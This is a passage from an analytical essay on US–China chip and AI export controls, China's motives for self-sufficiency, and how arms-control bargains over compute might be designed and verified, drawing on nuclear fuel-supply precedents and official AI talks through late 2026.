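| Date | Step | Stated aim | The other side's description or response |
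|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | China bars Micron's chips from critical infrastructure | Network security | The US Commerce Department says the move has "no basis in fact" |
| August 2023 | China requires export licences for gallium and germanium | National security | US officials object and call for more diverse supply |
| October 2023 | The US bans the slower AI chips designed for China | Closing loopholes that could help China's military | China calls it an abuse of export controls and restricts graphite three days later |
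| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory and blacklists 140 more entities | Slowing the production of advanced chips for military use | China bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US the next day |
| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths, two days after Trump announces steep tariffs | National security and non-proliferation | Some foreign car plants halt production for lack of magnets |
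| September–October 2025 | The US extends controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms; China extends rare-earth controls to some foreign goods with Chinese content | Preventing evasion; national security | Trump threatens a further 100% tariff, then both sides suspend the new rules for a year |

China's mineral controls, like America's chip controls, do little for the country's own supply. Beijing has mostly used them for bargaining. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Beijing suspended the October 2025 rules for two more months. China also extended a separate suspension covering gallium, germanium and other minerals, but only until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Such short extensions maintain the threat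 and suggest that Beijing values the controls more for deterring American restrictions than for weakening American industry.

China also copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad. Its October 2025 rules claimed authority over those made with small amounts of Chinese material, much as the 2020 American rule had covered foreign chips made with American tools.

American policy also loosened at times. In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world. It later allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips to China, which Beijing then discouraged.

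### China's draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The commerce ministry said it wanted to protect security, prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

A Chinese magazine writer, 荣 (2026), gives the draft's thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Exporters would need permission for a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. The draft would ban exports of models trained on the most sensitive Chinese data and of high-performing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Biden's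 officials had used the same 10^26 figure in the Diffusion Framework to decide which models to control.

Beijing's proposed AI export rules would exempt technology that companies have already published, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt even though both models have more than 2 trillion parameters, while the rules would cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

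A state trying to deny AI to its rival would not leave gaps as large as those in the draft, which is better suited to stopping foreigners from acquiring Chinese firms and unpublished technology. 荣 traces the draft partly to the case of Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to a takeover by Meta for $2–2.5 billion. Chinese officials forbade the sale in April 2026, and Manus confirmed in August that it would remain independent. Keeping firms and engineers at home is consistent with both hedging and efficiency as motives. But some of the technology the draft restricts has an obvious military use, including technology for writing malicious software with AI.

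China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presented the plan as protecting core technology while keeping China open. An analyst quoted by PBS News saw it as a reply to Western "sovereignty requirements" on AI. The American order in June that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's strongest models may have prompted the plan, but the Manus case had begun months earlier.

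New American measures followed within days. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to a former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026). The US government also told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, an order the Chinese commerce ministry called "overstretching the concept of national security" (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). Neither measure was clearly a reply to the draft, since the theft case dated from 2024 and the US government could have distrusted Chinese software without it.

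### The remote-access rule

In November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, said a new rule would stop Chinese companies from getting round existing limits by renting chips in third-country data centres. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users. Exporters also need additional licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

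China's foreign ministry called the rule coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Three days after the rule came out, Trump and Xi met warmly in Shenzhen but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). It was their third summit of the year, and analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three.

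### The case that Washington created the rival it feared

The Chinese government had wanted domestic chips and tools for decades, but Chinese companies preferred better foreign ones. American bans persuaded them to buy Chinese products, which Chinese planners had failed to do. Each blacklisted company became a customer for Chinese suppliers, and every other company had reason to fear that it would be next. These sales gave Chinese toolmakers the experience they had lacked, while American firms lost money they could have spent on research. China had been hedging slowly and partly for commercial reasons, but it now treated the effort as a national emergency. Washington took the resulting progress as proof that China had been seeking dominance all along and tightened the controls again, in the kind of spiral that Jervis described.

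The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes this case from the American side. It describes how a general concern about the misuse of AI became a policy aimed at China, and claims that China's leading AI developers are civilian firms with little or no connection to the military. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, adds that the American lead in AI models shrank from 12–14 months to 2–3 months while the controls tightened.

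Neither writer is neutral. Because they have published together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, so he knows the country but also has a reason to favour open trade. The claim about civilian firms is less reassuring than intended, because Graylin himself accepts that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it thinks critical interests are at stake.

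Graylin also describes the rivalry as a stag hunt in which the United States pursues superintelligence (the stag) while China puts ordinary AI to work (the hares). The comparison fits only if neither country can build superintelligence without the other's help, because no hunter in a stag hunt can catch the stag alone. If one country could, pursuing superintelligence alone might be rational as well as dangerous.

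### The case that the controls bought time

The opposite argument is that China would have pursued self-sufficiency in chips even without the broad export controls. Beijing had put its chip goals in writing by 2016 and in 2017 added a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, years before those controls. On this view, Chinese firms would have bought all the Nvidia chips and ASML machines they could get, while the state kept paying for substitutes until it no longer needed foreign suppliers. Continued sales would therefore have given China more compute and better-trained chip engineers without changing its ambitions.

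On this view, the controls have worked in the ways that matter, because SMIC still has no extreme ultraviolet machines and Chinese firms can't get enough good AI chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. AsiaOne credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead. After the November rule, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described developers under pressure from the US government and American competitors. Graylin, too, concedes that export controls could provide time to adapt and strengthen defences in a conflict.

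This argument is weakest where it relies on a written goal as evidence of a constant level of effort. *Made in China 2025* set ambitious targets, but many Chinese fabs kept buying foreign tools until they feared losing access to them.

### What researchers have measured

The figures on computing power support the view that the controls gave the United States time. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The United States had about 75% of their combined performance and China 15%. The catalogue covers at most a fifth of world capacity, and Chinese owners publish less, so China's true share may be higher. American companies also spend far more on data centres, which would have put them ahead even without the controls.

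Smuggling makes the comparison even less certain. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls lost about $130 billion in market value. These suppliers also became more likely to drop other Chinese customers that were not under controls. This supports the argument that the controls backfired, because even companies Washington had not targeted lost American suppliers and had to look for others.

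Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had diverged in each field over the same period. In fields where it had diverged, Chinese firms took out more patents but had lower productivity and market value. This is roughly what one would expect from a hedge, which gives a country more technology of its own but makes its firms less efficient.

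The October 2022 rules did less harm to American toolmakers than the companies had feared. Lam Research expected to lose $2–2.5 billion of sales in 2023. Instead, Chinese customers hurried to buy the tools that the rules still allowed, and China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 26% to 42% in the year to June 2024.

Evidence on Chinese research is thinner and mostly predates the chip controls. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn and colleagues, examined rising political tension from 2016 to 2019. It found that scientists in China cited American work much less, but their average output did not fall. Researchers who need thousands of restricted processors could struggle much more than the average scientist.

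### The counterfactual problem

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to know how China would have behaved without them. For example, revenue at Naura, China's largest chip toolmaker, grew about 43% a year from 2018 to 2021 and about 45% a year from 2021 to 2024. The October 2022 rules may have raised Naura's growth even though the rate barely changed, because most firms slow as they grow and the rules may have brought it new customers. The earlier years also included American pressure, with the ZTE ban in 2018 and the Huawei ban in 2019, so they don't show how Naura would have grown without it.

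Commercial jet engines offer a comparison with chips because Washington let China buy them. China still funded an engine of its own, but its C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with imported engines. This suggests that self-reliance policy does not depend on foreign threats, but that buyers feel less urgency to switch when they can import. The comparison is rough, because safety rules also slow the replacement of an engine.

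The two arguments can both be right at different dates. Suppose that without controls China could import 100 units of compute a year and make 10 at home, with home output growing 20% a year. With controls, imports fall to 40, but frightened customers make home output grow 50% a year. After t years China's yearly supply would be

without controls: 100 + 10 × 1.2^t

with controls: 40 + 10 × 1.5^t

| Years after the controls | Supply without controls | Supply with controls |
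|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 50 |
| 4 | 121 | 91 |
| 5 | 125 | 116 |
| 6 | 130 | 154 |

In this example, the controls hold China back for more than five years and then leave it stronger. If home output grew only 35% a year under the controls, that change would come in the eighth year. These numbers are invented, and imports would probably grow as well. But slightly more than four years have passed since October 2022, and at either growth rate China would still have less compute at that point than it would have had without the controls. A shortage of chips in China today is therefore consistent with both arguments.

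Whether the chip export controls help the United States depends largely on when AI matters most. They will have been worth it if the decisive years come while they still hold China back, but they will have helped China if those years come later. American officials have disagreed about this. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the Biden administration worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, would come soon and give its owner a lasting advantage. They therefore restricted chip exports to China. Several Trump officials doubted this and wanted the world, including China, to run on American technology.

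### Who promoted the race

Transformer lists many people with something to gain who have promoted the idea that the United States is racing China to AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that the country quickest to put AI into warfare would win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote an essay urging a trillion-dollar effort to beat China and then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official concluded this was a sales pitch.

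But the companies cite the race to support different policies, so their appeals to it are weak evidence about China. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter export controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia, which sells the chips, argues that America wins by selling them widely. Others have cited China when lobbying against safety laws, including a 2024 California bill that would have required tests of powerful models.

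Critics of the race have interests too. Transformer's main funder, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for work at CSET and RAND that shaped the Biden controls. The article discloses this and still criticises that work, which makes the criticism more credible. Its author also favours more international cooperation. These interests do not show whether the race is real. Arms makers have profited from real threats, such as German rearmament, as well as from false ones, such as the missile gap.

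### Adoption or general AI

Chinese official documents give more support to the critics. The AI-plus plan of August 2025 does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on using AI across the economy. The 15th Five-Year Plan says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. China's top planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The state has not gathered the country's scarce chips into one place, which a crash programme to build AGI would probably require.

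Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership group, called for attention to general AI, though the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI. Alibaba's leaders have named AGI as the company's main goal, and in February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on AI and cloud computing.

Graylin puts the AI investment of American technology firms at more than $800 billion a year, about 45 times Alibaba's yearly sum. China's low spending is poor evidence of what it wants, because Chinese firms have less money and can't buy the best chips. A Beijing-based specialist quoted by Transformer says Chinese laboratories have so few advanced chips that betting everything on scale would make no sense. If so, China prefers adoption partly because of the American controls, and its laboratories might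 race harder if they had the means.

Some American analysts think Washington underestimates China. In 2025 William Hannas and colleagues at CSET argued that Americans focus on Chinese chatbots and overlook state-backed work on other routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as systems modelled on the brain or embodied in robots. The publication Transformer cites some of the same research as a sign that China has no single strategy for an AI race. The research fits both interpretations, because a state that funds several approaches may be undecided or unwilling to depend on one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like effort to reach AGI, but it offered little public evidence that China had such a project.

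Outsiders would probably notice a large secret programme, because it would need chips, electricity and engineers, and they have already noticed far smaller movements of Nvidia processors. This weakens another reply open to defenders of the race idea, that a secret programme would not appear in a published plan.

China's approach to AI may be changing. AsiaOne reports that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to develop their own versions. The draft export controls single out models that rank in the world's top ten, which is hard to reconcile with viewing AI as a technology comparable to electricity. On the published record, the Chinese state has mainly pursued wide adoption, but during 2026 it began to treat the strongest models as strategic assets. That supports American caution, but not the claim that Beijing was already racing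 for AGI when Washington imposed its controls.

### How well China has read the United States

Chinese officials explain American policy simply as an effort to keep China down. Xi said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China. Sullivan's remark about the largest possible lead is the best evidence for this view, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by describing a race for "global dominance". The Chinese account is largely right about advanced chips, because the controls do aim to hold China back.

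It is less accurate about the rest. Sullivan was speaking of a few foundational technologies, and in April 2023 he denied that the controls were a "technology blockade". American firms could still sell China most ordinary chips, and they sold it record amounts of equipment for making older types of chips. But the list of restricted goods grew almost every year, so Chinese officials had reason to doubt that it would stay short. The CHIPS Act, apart from its ten-year condition, would make sense for a country worried only about Taiwan.

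Chinese observers can also overestimate how united Washington is. BIS stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed BIS's remote-access rule. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. An analyst who read only the rules would have missed this reluctance to enforce them.

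The Chinese government's public statements are weak evidence of what it believes. In October and November 2026, its ministries used nearly the same words about a ban on government software, a set of sanctions and a chip rule, although the three differ greatly in how much harm they do. Beijing also justifies its own mineral and AI controls on national security grounds, a justification it condemns when the United States uses it.

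The idea of American containment benefits some groups in China, as the idea of an AI race does in the United States. Chinese toolmakers and chipmakers gain a protected market, and security agencies gain influence over companies, but advocates of AI safety lose out. Samm Sacks of the research organisation New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety limits.

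## What the motives mean for arms control on AI and chips

A government that wants its rival to accept limits on AI has to offer something in return, and the right offer depends on why the rival is investing in AI. **Arms control** is an agreement between rivals to limit weapons or the means of making them. It could restrict how armed forces use AI, how large a model anyone may train, or how many advanced processors a country may own. The United States and China have no binding agreement on any of these.

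### Matching the offer to the motive

A hedging state fears losing its foreign supply, so it may give up some capacity if that supply becomes dependable. For example, Washington could guarantee China a fixed number of processors every year for ten years, and in return China could cap its largest training runs and let inspectors check them. A state that wants efficiency cares more about customers and might accept the same cap in exchange for lower tariffs or a share of public contracts.

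A state that seeks primacy wants the lead itself, which no rival will sell. It will keep an agreement only if cheating costs more than it brings. Let B be the gain from cheating unnoticed, P the loss if inspectors find out, and d the chance that they do. Cheating does not pay when

d × P ≥ (1 − d) × B, or d ≥ B ÷ (B + P)

If a secret lead is worth 100 and the penalty costs 50, inspectors need at least a two-in-three chance of catching a cheat.

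| Motive | Offer that could work | What a wrong offer does |
|---|---|---|
| Security hedge | Assured supply | Threats confirm the fear; sales without a guarantee leave it in place |
| Efficiency | Market access | A supply guarantee costs the supplier something and changes little |
| Primacy | Verification, with penalties that outweigh the gain | Assured supply speeds the build-up |
| Autarky | Probably none that involves imports | Any supply offer looks like a trap |
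| Domestic politics | Limits that spare local plants and jobs | Legislators or local leaders block the deal |

The US offered to sell China a good processor, Nvidia's H200, but this was the wrong kind of offer because Washington did not promise that sales would continue. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from China and attributed this to Chinese efforts to build their own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

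Reliable supply can do more damage when the buyer wants conquest. American oil, for example, helped Japan to fight in China until 1941.

Even a well-matched offer has opponents. A guaranteed supply of Nvidia processors would please Alibaba but take customers from Huawei. China would also have to believe the guarantee, and Washington's reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip and Anthropic's models have made that harder. Chinese officials would want something firmer than a licence, such as processors delivered in advance.

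### Counting chips while few firms make them

Concentrated production makes a cap on compute easier to check. Inspectors who could read the order books of TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers would know about most of the AI processors in the world. In Farrell and Newman's terms, whoever oversees a hub gains both information and the power to exclude others. Inspectors need that information to verify the cap, and the overseer could punish cheaters by excluding them.

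Suppose an agreement requires governments to declare every training run above 10^26 operations, the threshold in China's draft export rules. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second, and is busy 40% of the time, performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. Completing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 32,000 processors, which draw roughly 32 megawatts. Somebody could hide a site like that among ordinary data centres, but buying 32,000 processors from a single foundry would be harder to hide.

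Every successful self-sufficiency programme weakens this method. Estimates of how many AI processors Huawei made in 2025 differ by 200,000. If those processors were as fast as the one in the example, 200,000 of them would be enough for six undeclared runs at a time. There is no comparable doubt about the number of chips Nvidia orders from TSMC, although smugglers can still move them after the sale. CNAS's central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which would be enough for four more runs.

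The count also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, a model that needs 32,000 processors today would need about 3,600 in two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold and checking smaller sites. A finished model is also a file that a thief or an ally can copy without buying a chip.

### Whether a secure state bargains more easily

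A serious counterargument is that domestic chip plants make it safer for a country to sign an arms control agreement. A country that depends on foreign chips takes a great risk by signing, because the supplier may later break its promise, whereas a country with its own plants can manage without the supplier.

Suppose a hedging state gains 10 from an agreement that holds and loses L from one that the supplier breaks. If the supplier breaks it with probability q, signing makes sense when q is at most 10 ÷ (10 + L). Home production lowers L, but it also lowers P, the penalty a foreign supplier can impose on a state that cheats, because being cut off does less harm. The next table keeps the gain from cheating at 100.

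| Position | Loss if the supplier breaks its promise | Highest risk of this that a hedger would accept | Penalty for cheating | Chance of detection needed to deter a primacy seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully dependent | 40 | 20% | 50 | 67% |
| Half self-sufficient | 20 | 33% | 30 | 77% |
| Self-sufficient | 0 | Any | 10 | 91% |

With these invented numbers, domestic chip plants make an agreement easier to sign but harder to enforce. If China is mainly hedging, its progress in chips should make it more willing to agree, but if it mainly wants primacy, the same progress removes the means of enforcing an agreement against it. American officials can't tell from the plants which motive is stronger.

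Inspections inside the new plants would restore some of the oversight that self-sufficiency removes. Leading-edge fabs are large and few, and a monitor who counted wafers going in and processors coming out would not need TSMC's records. But the count would reveal yields, which Chinese chipmakers guard closely and American officials would like to know. China would probably want monitors in the fabs in Arizona in exchange.

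American leverage is greatest while Chinese chipmakers still need foreign tools and memory, so Washington has reason to bargain early and Beijing has reason to wait. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) interprets Chinese diplomacy at the May 2026 summit as an effort to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A state would want such a delay whether it sought primacy or was only hedging for its security.

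### Nuclear hedging and fuel security

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear fuel since the 1970s. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5% uranium-235, while weapons generally use about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and reaching reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. A country that enriches uranium to secure its fuel supply therefore also moves closer to being able to build a bomb.

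In *Never Say Never Again* (2003), Ariel Levite, an Israeli nuclear official, gave the name **nuclear hedging** to the strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, the option of building nuclear weapons within weeks to a few years. His leading example was Japan, which has enrichment and plutonium plants but no weapons. A security hedge in chips is different because it insures against lost supply. But a large home chip industry could serve both purposes, since it protects car factories from shortages and shortens the time a state would need to build powerful military AI.

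Some countries had good reason to worry about their supply of reactor fuel. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new enrichment orders, and the next year Brazil turned to West Germany for help building its own fuel industry. After a 1978 law tightened American export conditions, the United States stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur reactors despite a long-term contract. Iran lent France $1 billion in the 1970s towards an enrichment plant. It cancelled its order for enriched uranium after the 1979 revolution, then asked for the uranium again, and France refused. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since.

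Supply assurances were meant to reduce this fear. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for an international fuel bank, and governments gave about $100 million more. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, stocked the bank in Kazakhstan with 90 tonnes of enriched uranium, about one full load for a large reactor. A country may buy from the bank if politics rather than price has interrupted its supply, if it cannot get fuel on the market, and if inspectors have found no diversion of its nuclear material. Russia keeps a separate reserve at Angarsk.

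### Who accepted the assurances

The United Arab Emirates went furthest, giving up uranium enrichment altogether in a 2009 agreement with the United States. The agreement lets it seek better terms if a neighbour gets them. It then bought South Korean reactors and signed fuel contracts with several companies. This is how an efficiency seeker, or a hedger with several reliable suppliers, ought to behave.

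Iran accepted Russian fuel for its Bushehr reactor but rejected Russia's 2005–06 offer to enrich uranium for it in Russia. Iran's enrichment programme made little sense as insurance against a fuel cutoff, since Russia already supplied its only power reactor, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, far above what such reactors use. But a refusal alone is weak evidence that a country wants a bomb, because Brazil also insisted on enriching its own uranium and has never built one.

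Many developing countries objected to the fuel bank during its design because they feared that rich states would use it to take away their right to enrich uranium. The IAEA therefore did not require customers to give up that right. No state drew on the bank in its first years, which could mean that the fuel market worked or that the countries causing the most worry never wanted fuel. An unused bank can still be useful, but its record is not evidence that it changed any country's plans.

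In 2015 Iran agreed to cap enrichment at 3.67% and its stock of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years, under close inspection, in return for relief from sanctions. This combination of market access and verification secured limits that an offer of fuel had not. Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed them the next year. Chinese officials know this history, which gives them a reason to doubt an American promise about chips.

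### Where the comparison with chips fails

The comparison with nuclear arms control is strongest for chip production, because fabs, like enrichment plants, are expensive, few in number and dependent on specialised equipment. It is much weaker for what happens to the chips after they are made.

An inspector can tell uranium fuel from weapons material by measuring a sample's enrichment level, but there is no equivalent measurement for a processor. Dodge, a nuclear policy analyst, and Hochberg, a physicist, make the same point about AI models in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). The same model can draft a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to see.

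Enriched uranium also keeps for decades, while AI processors lose value within a few years. A reserve of 100,000 H200s would cost $2.7 billion at $27,000 each. If the chips lasted five years, the reserve would lose about $540 million in value a year, more than three times what donors pledged for the whole fuel bank. A chip reserve would therefore have to be a continuing right to buy new chips, which would leave the buyer dependent on the supplier again.

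A country that gives up uranium enrichment loses a small industry and can buy from several competing foreign suppliers. If it gave up advanced chips, it could lose one of the world's most profitable businesses and have to rely on suppliers that mostly obey one government. The fuel bank was also designed for countries that had already promised not to build nuclear weapons. Neither the United States nor China has made such a promise about AI, and each would be asking an equal for restraint. A supply guarantee modelled on the fuel bank would therefore suit Brazil or Indonesia better than China.

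### The case that China would exploit an agreement

Dodge and Hochberg, writing in the journal of a Virginia institute long sceptical of arms control, think Beijing wants limits on AI for two reasons. The first is that American courts would make American firms obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could let Chinese firms ignore it. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. The second, they argue, is that China is behind in foundation models and hardware, so slowing everyone else down would help it catch up.

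The second reason depends on how the treaty sets its limit. In one catalogue of AI supercomputers, the United States had about five times China's computing performance. A common ceiling at the American level would let China increase its performance about fivefold while the United States could not add any. A freeze at current levels would preserve the American lead if both sides complied. The objection is therefore strong against a common ceiling and much weaker against a freeze, but China would be less likely to sign a freeze.

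They use Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civil nuclear technology, as their precedent for dual-use agreements. Some of the knowledge and equipment later helped weapons programmes, and they cite sources on India, Pakistan and Iran. They expect China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization to spread technology in the same way while Beijing writes the rules. This is a good argument against promising technology in return for vague commitments, but it does not apply to a deal that exchanges finished processors for inspections.

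Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time, model weights and engineers are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Yet they recommend using lithography tools and advanced packaging to hold China back. If a government can track those goods well enough to deny them, it can also learn a good deal about how many processors are made with them, though not about how people use the processors. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Dodge and Hochberg cite, for example, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude, an American company's model, so counting China's chips would not have revealed it.

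### The case that the race itself breeds mistrust

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing starts from the opposite concern, arguing that talk of a race leads officials to read "even defensive or precautionary measures" as offensive, which is the security dilemma. Such talk also rewards speed over safety and makes sharing information look like weakness. Xiao adds a danger that chips alone do not create, which is that a distrustful rival could mistake an AI malfunction for an attack and have little time to find out.

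Xiao proposes four steps instead of a grand bargain: exchanges on how to test models for safety, exercises that rehearse accidents, shared definitions, and a way to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain. These steps require little from either side and would help under almost any motive, since even a state seeking primacy does not want to fight over a software fault, but they would not limit anything. Xiao also treats mistrust mainly as a product of language and does not discuss military-civil fusion or how either side could check the other's promises.

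Other Chinese writers are more inclined to see a contest with the United States. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators attributed American interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected further American curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Fudan University (2026), however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising after the May summit.

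### What could replace traditional arms control

The 2025 papers that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and RAND commissioned broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI, though they disagree about much else. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the fullest explanation in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely mixed, and often so alike, that inspectors would have to see a country's military and commercial secrets to verify anything.

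Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI recognisable instead of trying to control AI as such. An "AI cartel" of leading states and firms would require distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols for military systems. Companies might join to win government contracts, share the cost of compliance, or avoid losing markets. These requirements would address the problem that Kot calls dual-use distinguishability. But the threat of exclusion works only on firms that need the cartel's markets or suppliers, so Chinese self-sufficiency would weaken this plan as well.

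The other papers are relevant to how tempting it would be to cheat. James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces or defend itself perfectly against them. If leaders believed this, they would expect to gain less from a secret lead, which would lower B in the earlier formula and make honesty easier to enforce. Karl Mueller warns that beliefs matter more than the facts, because a government that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still attack first.

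Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race to AGI might be safer, because she considers the long, uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous. Miles Brundage, by contrast, thinks racing makes firms and states cut corners, and he calls for common standards, verification and incentives. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which governments tend to give up first when they are worried about security.

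### Official talks up to December 2026

Official contact on AI has grown quickly from a low base. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the phrase, with the US promoting deals and China setting out a doctrine.

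In New York on 20 September, US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026)). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, at their Washington summit, the two presidents set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The two official texts match closely, except that the White House version uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

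The incident channel resembles what Xiao proposed, but it still lacks rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. According to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, Bessent said in a November speech that the new round of dialogue had begun and that the two governments were still building direct channels for warnings.

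Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This covers more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but "major" and "involved" are vague. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

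Recent diplomacy on nuclear weapons shows how far talks between the major powers are from setting limits. The United States, China and Russia declared in Shenzhen that nobody could win a nuclear war, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. China has long refused formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). It could use the same reasoning to refuse a freeze on compute. President Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

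None of these steps trades limits on AI for a supply of chips. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, as Ng reported. The talks so far aim to prevent accidents, which is compatible with every motive for investment, and have not addressed a bargain over chips.

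### What middle powers could add or block

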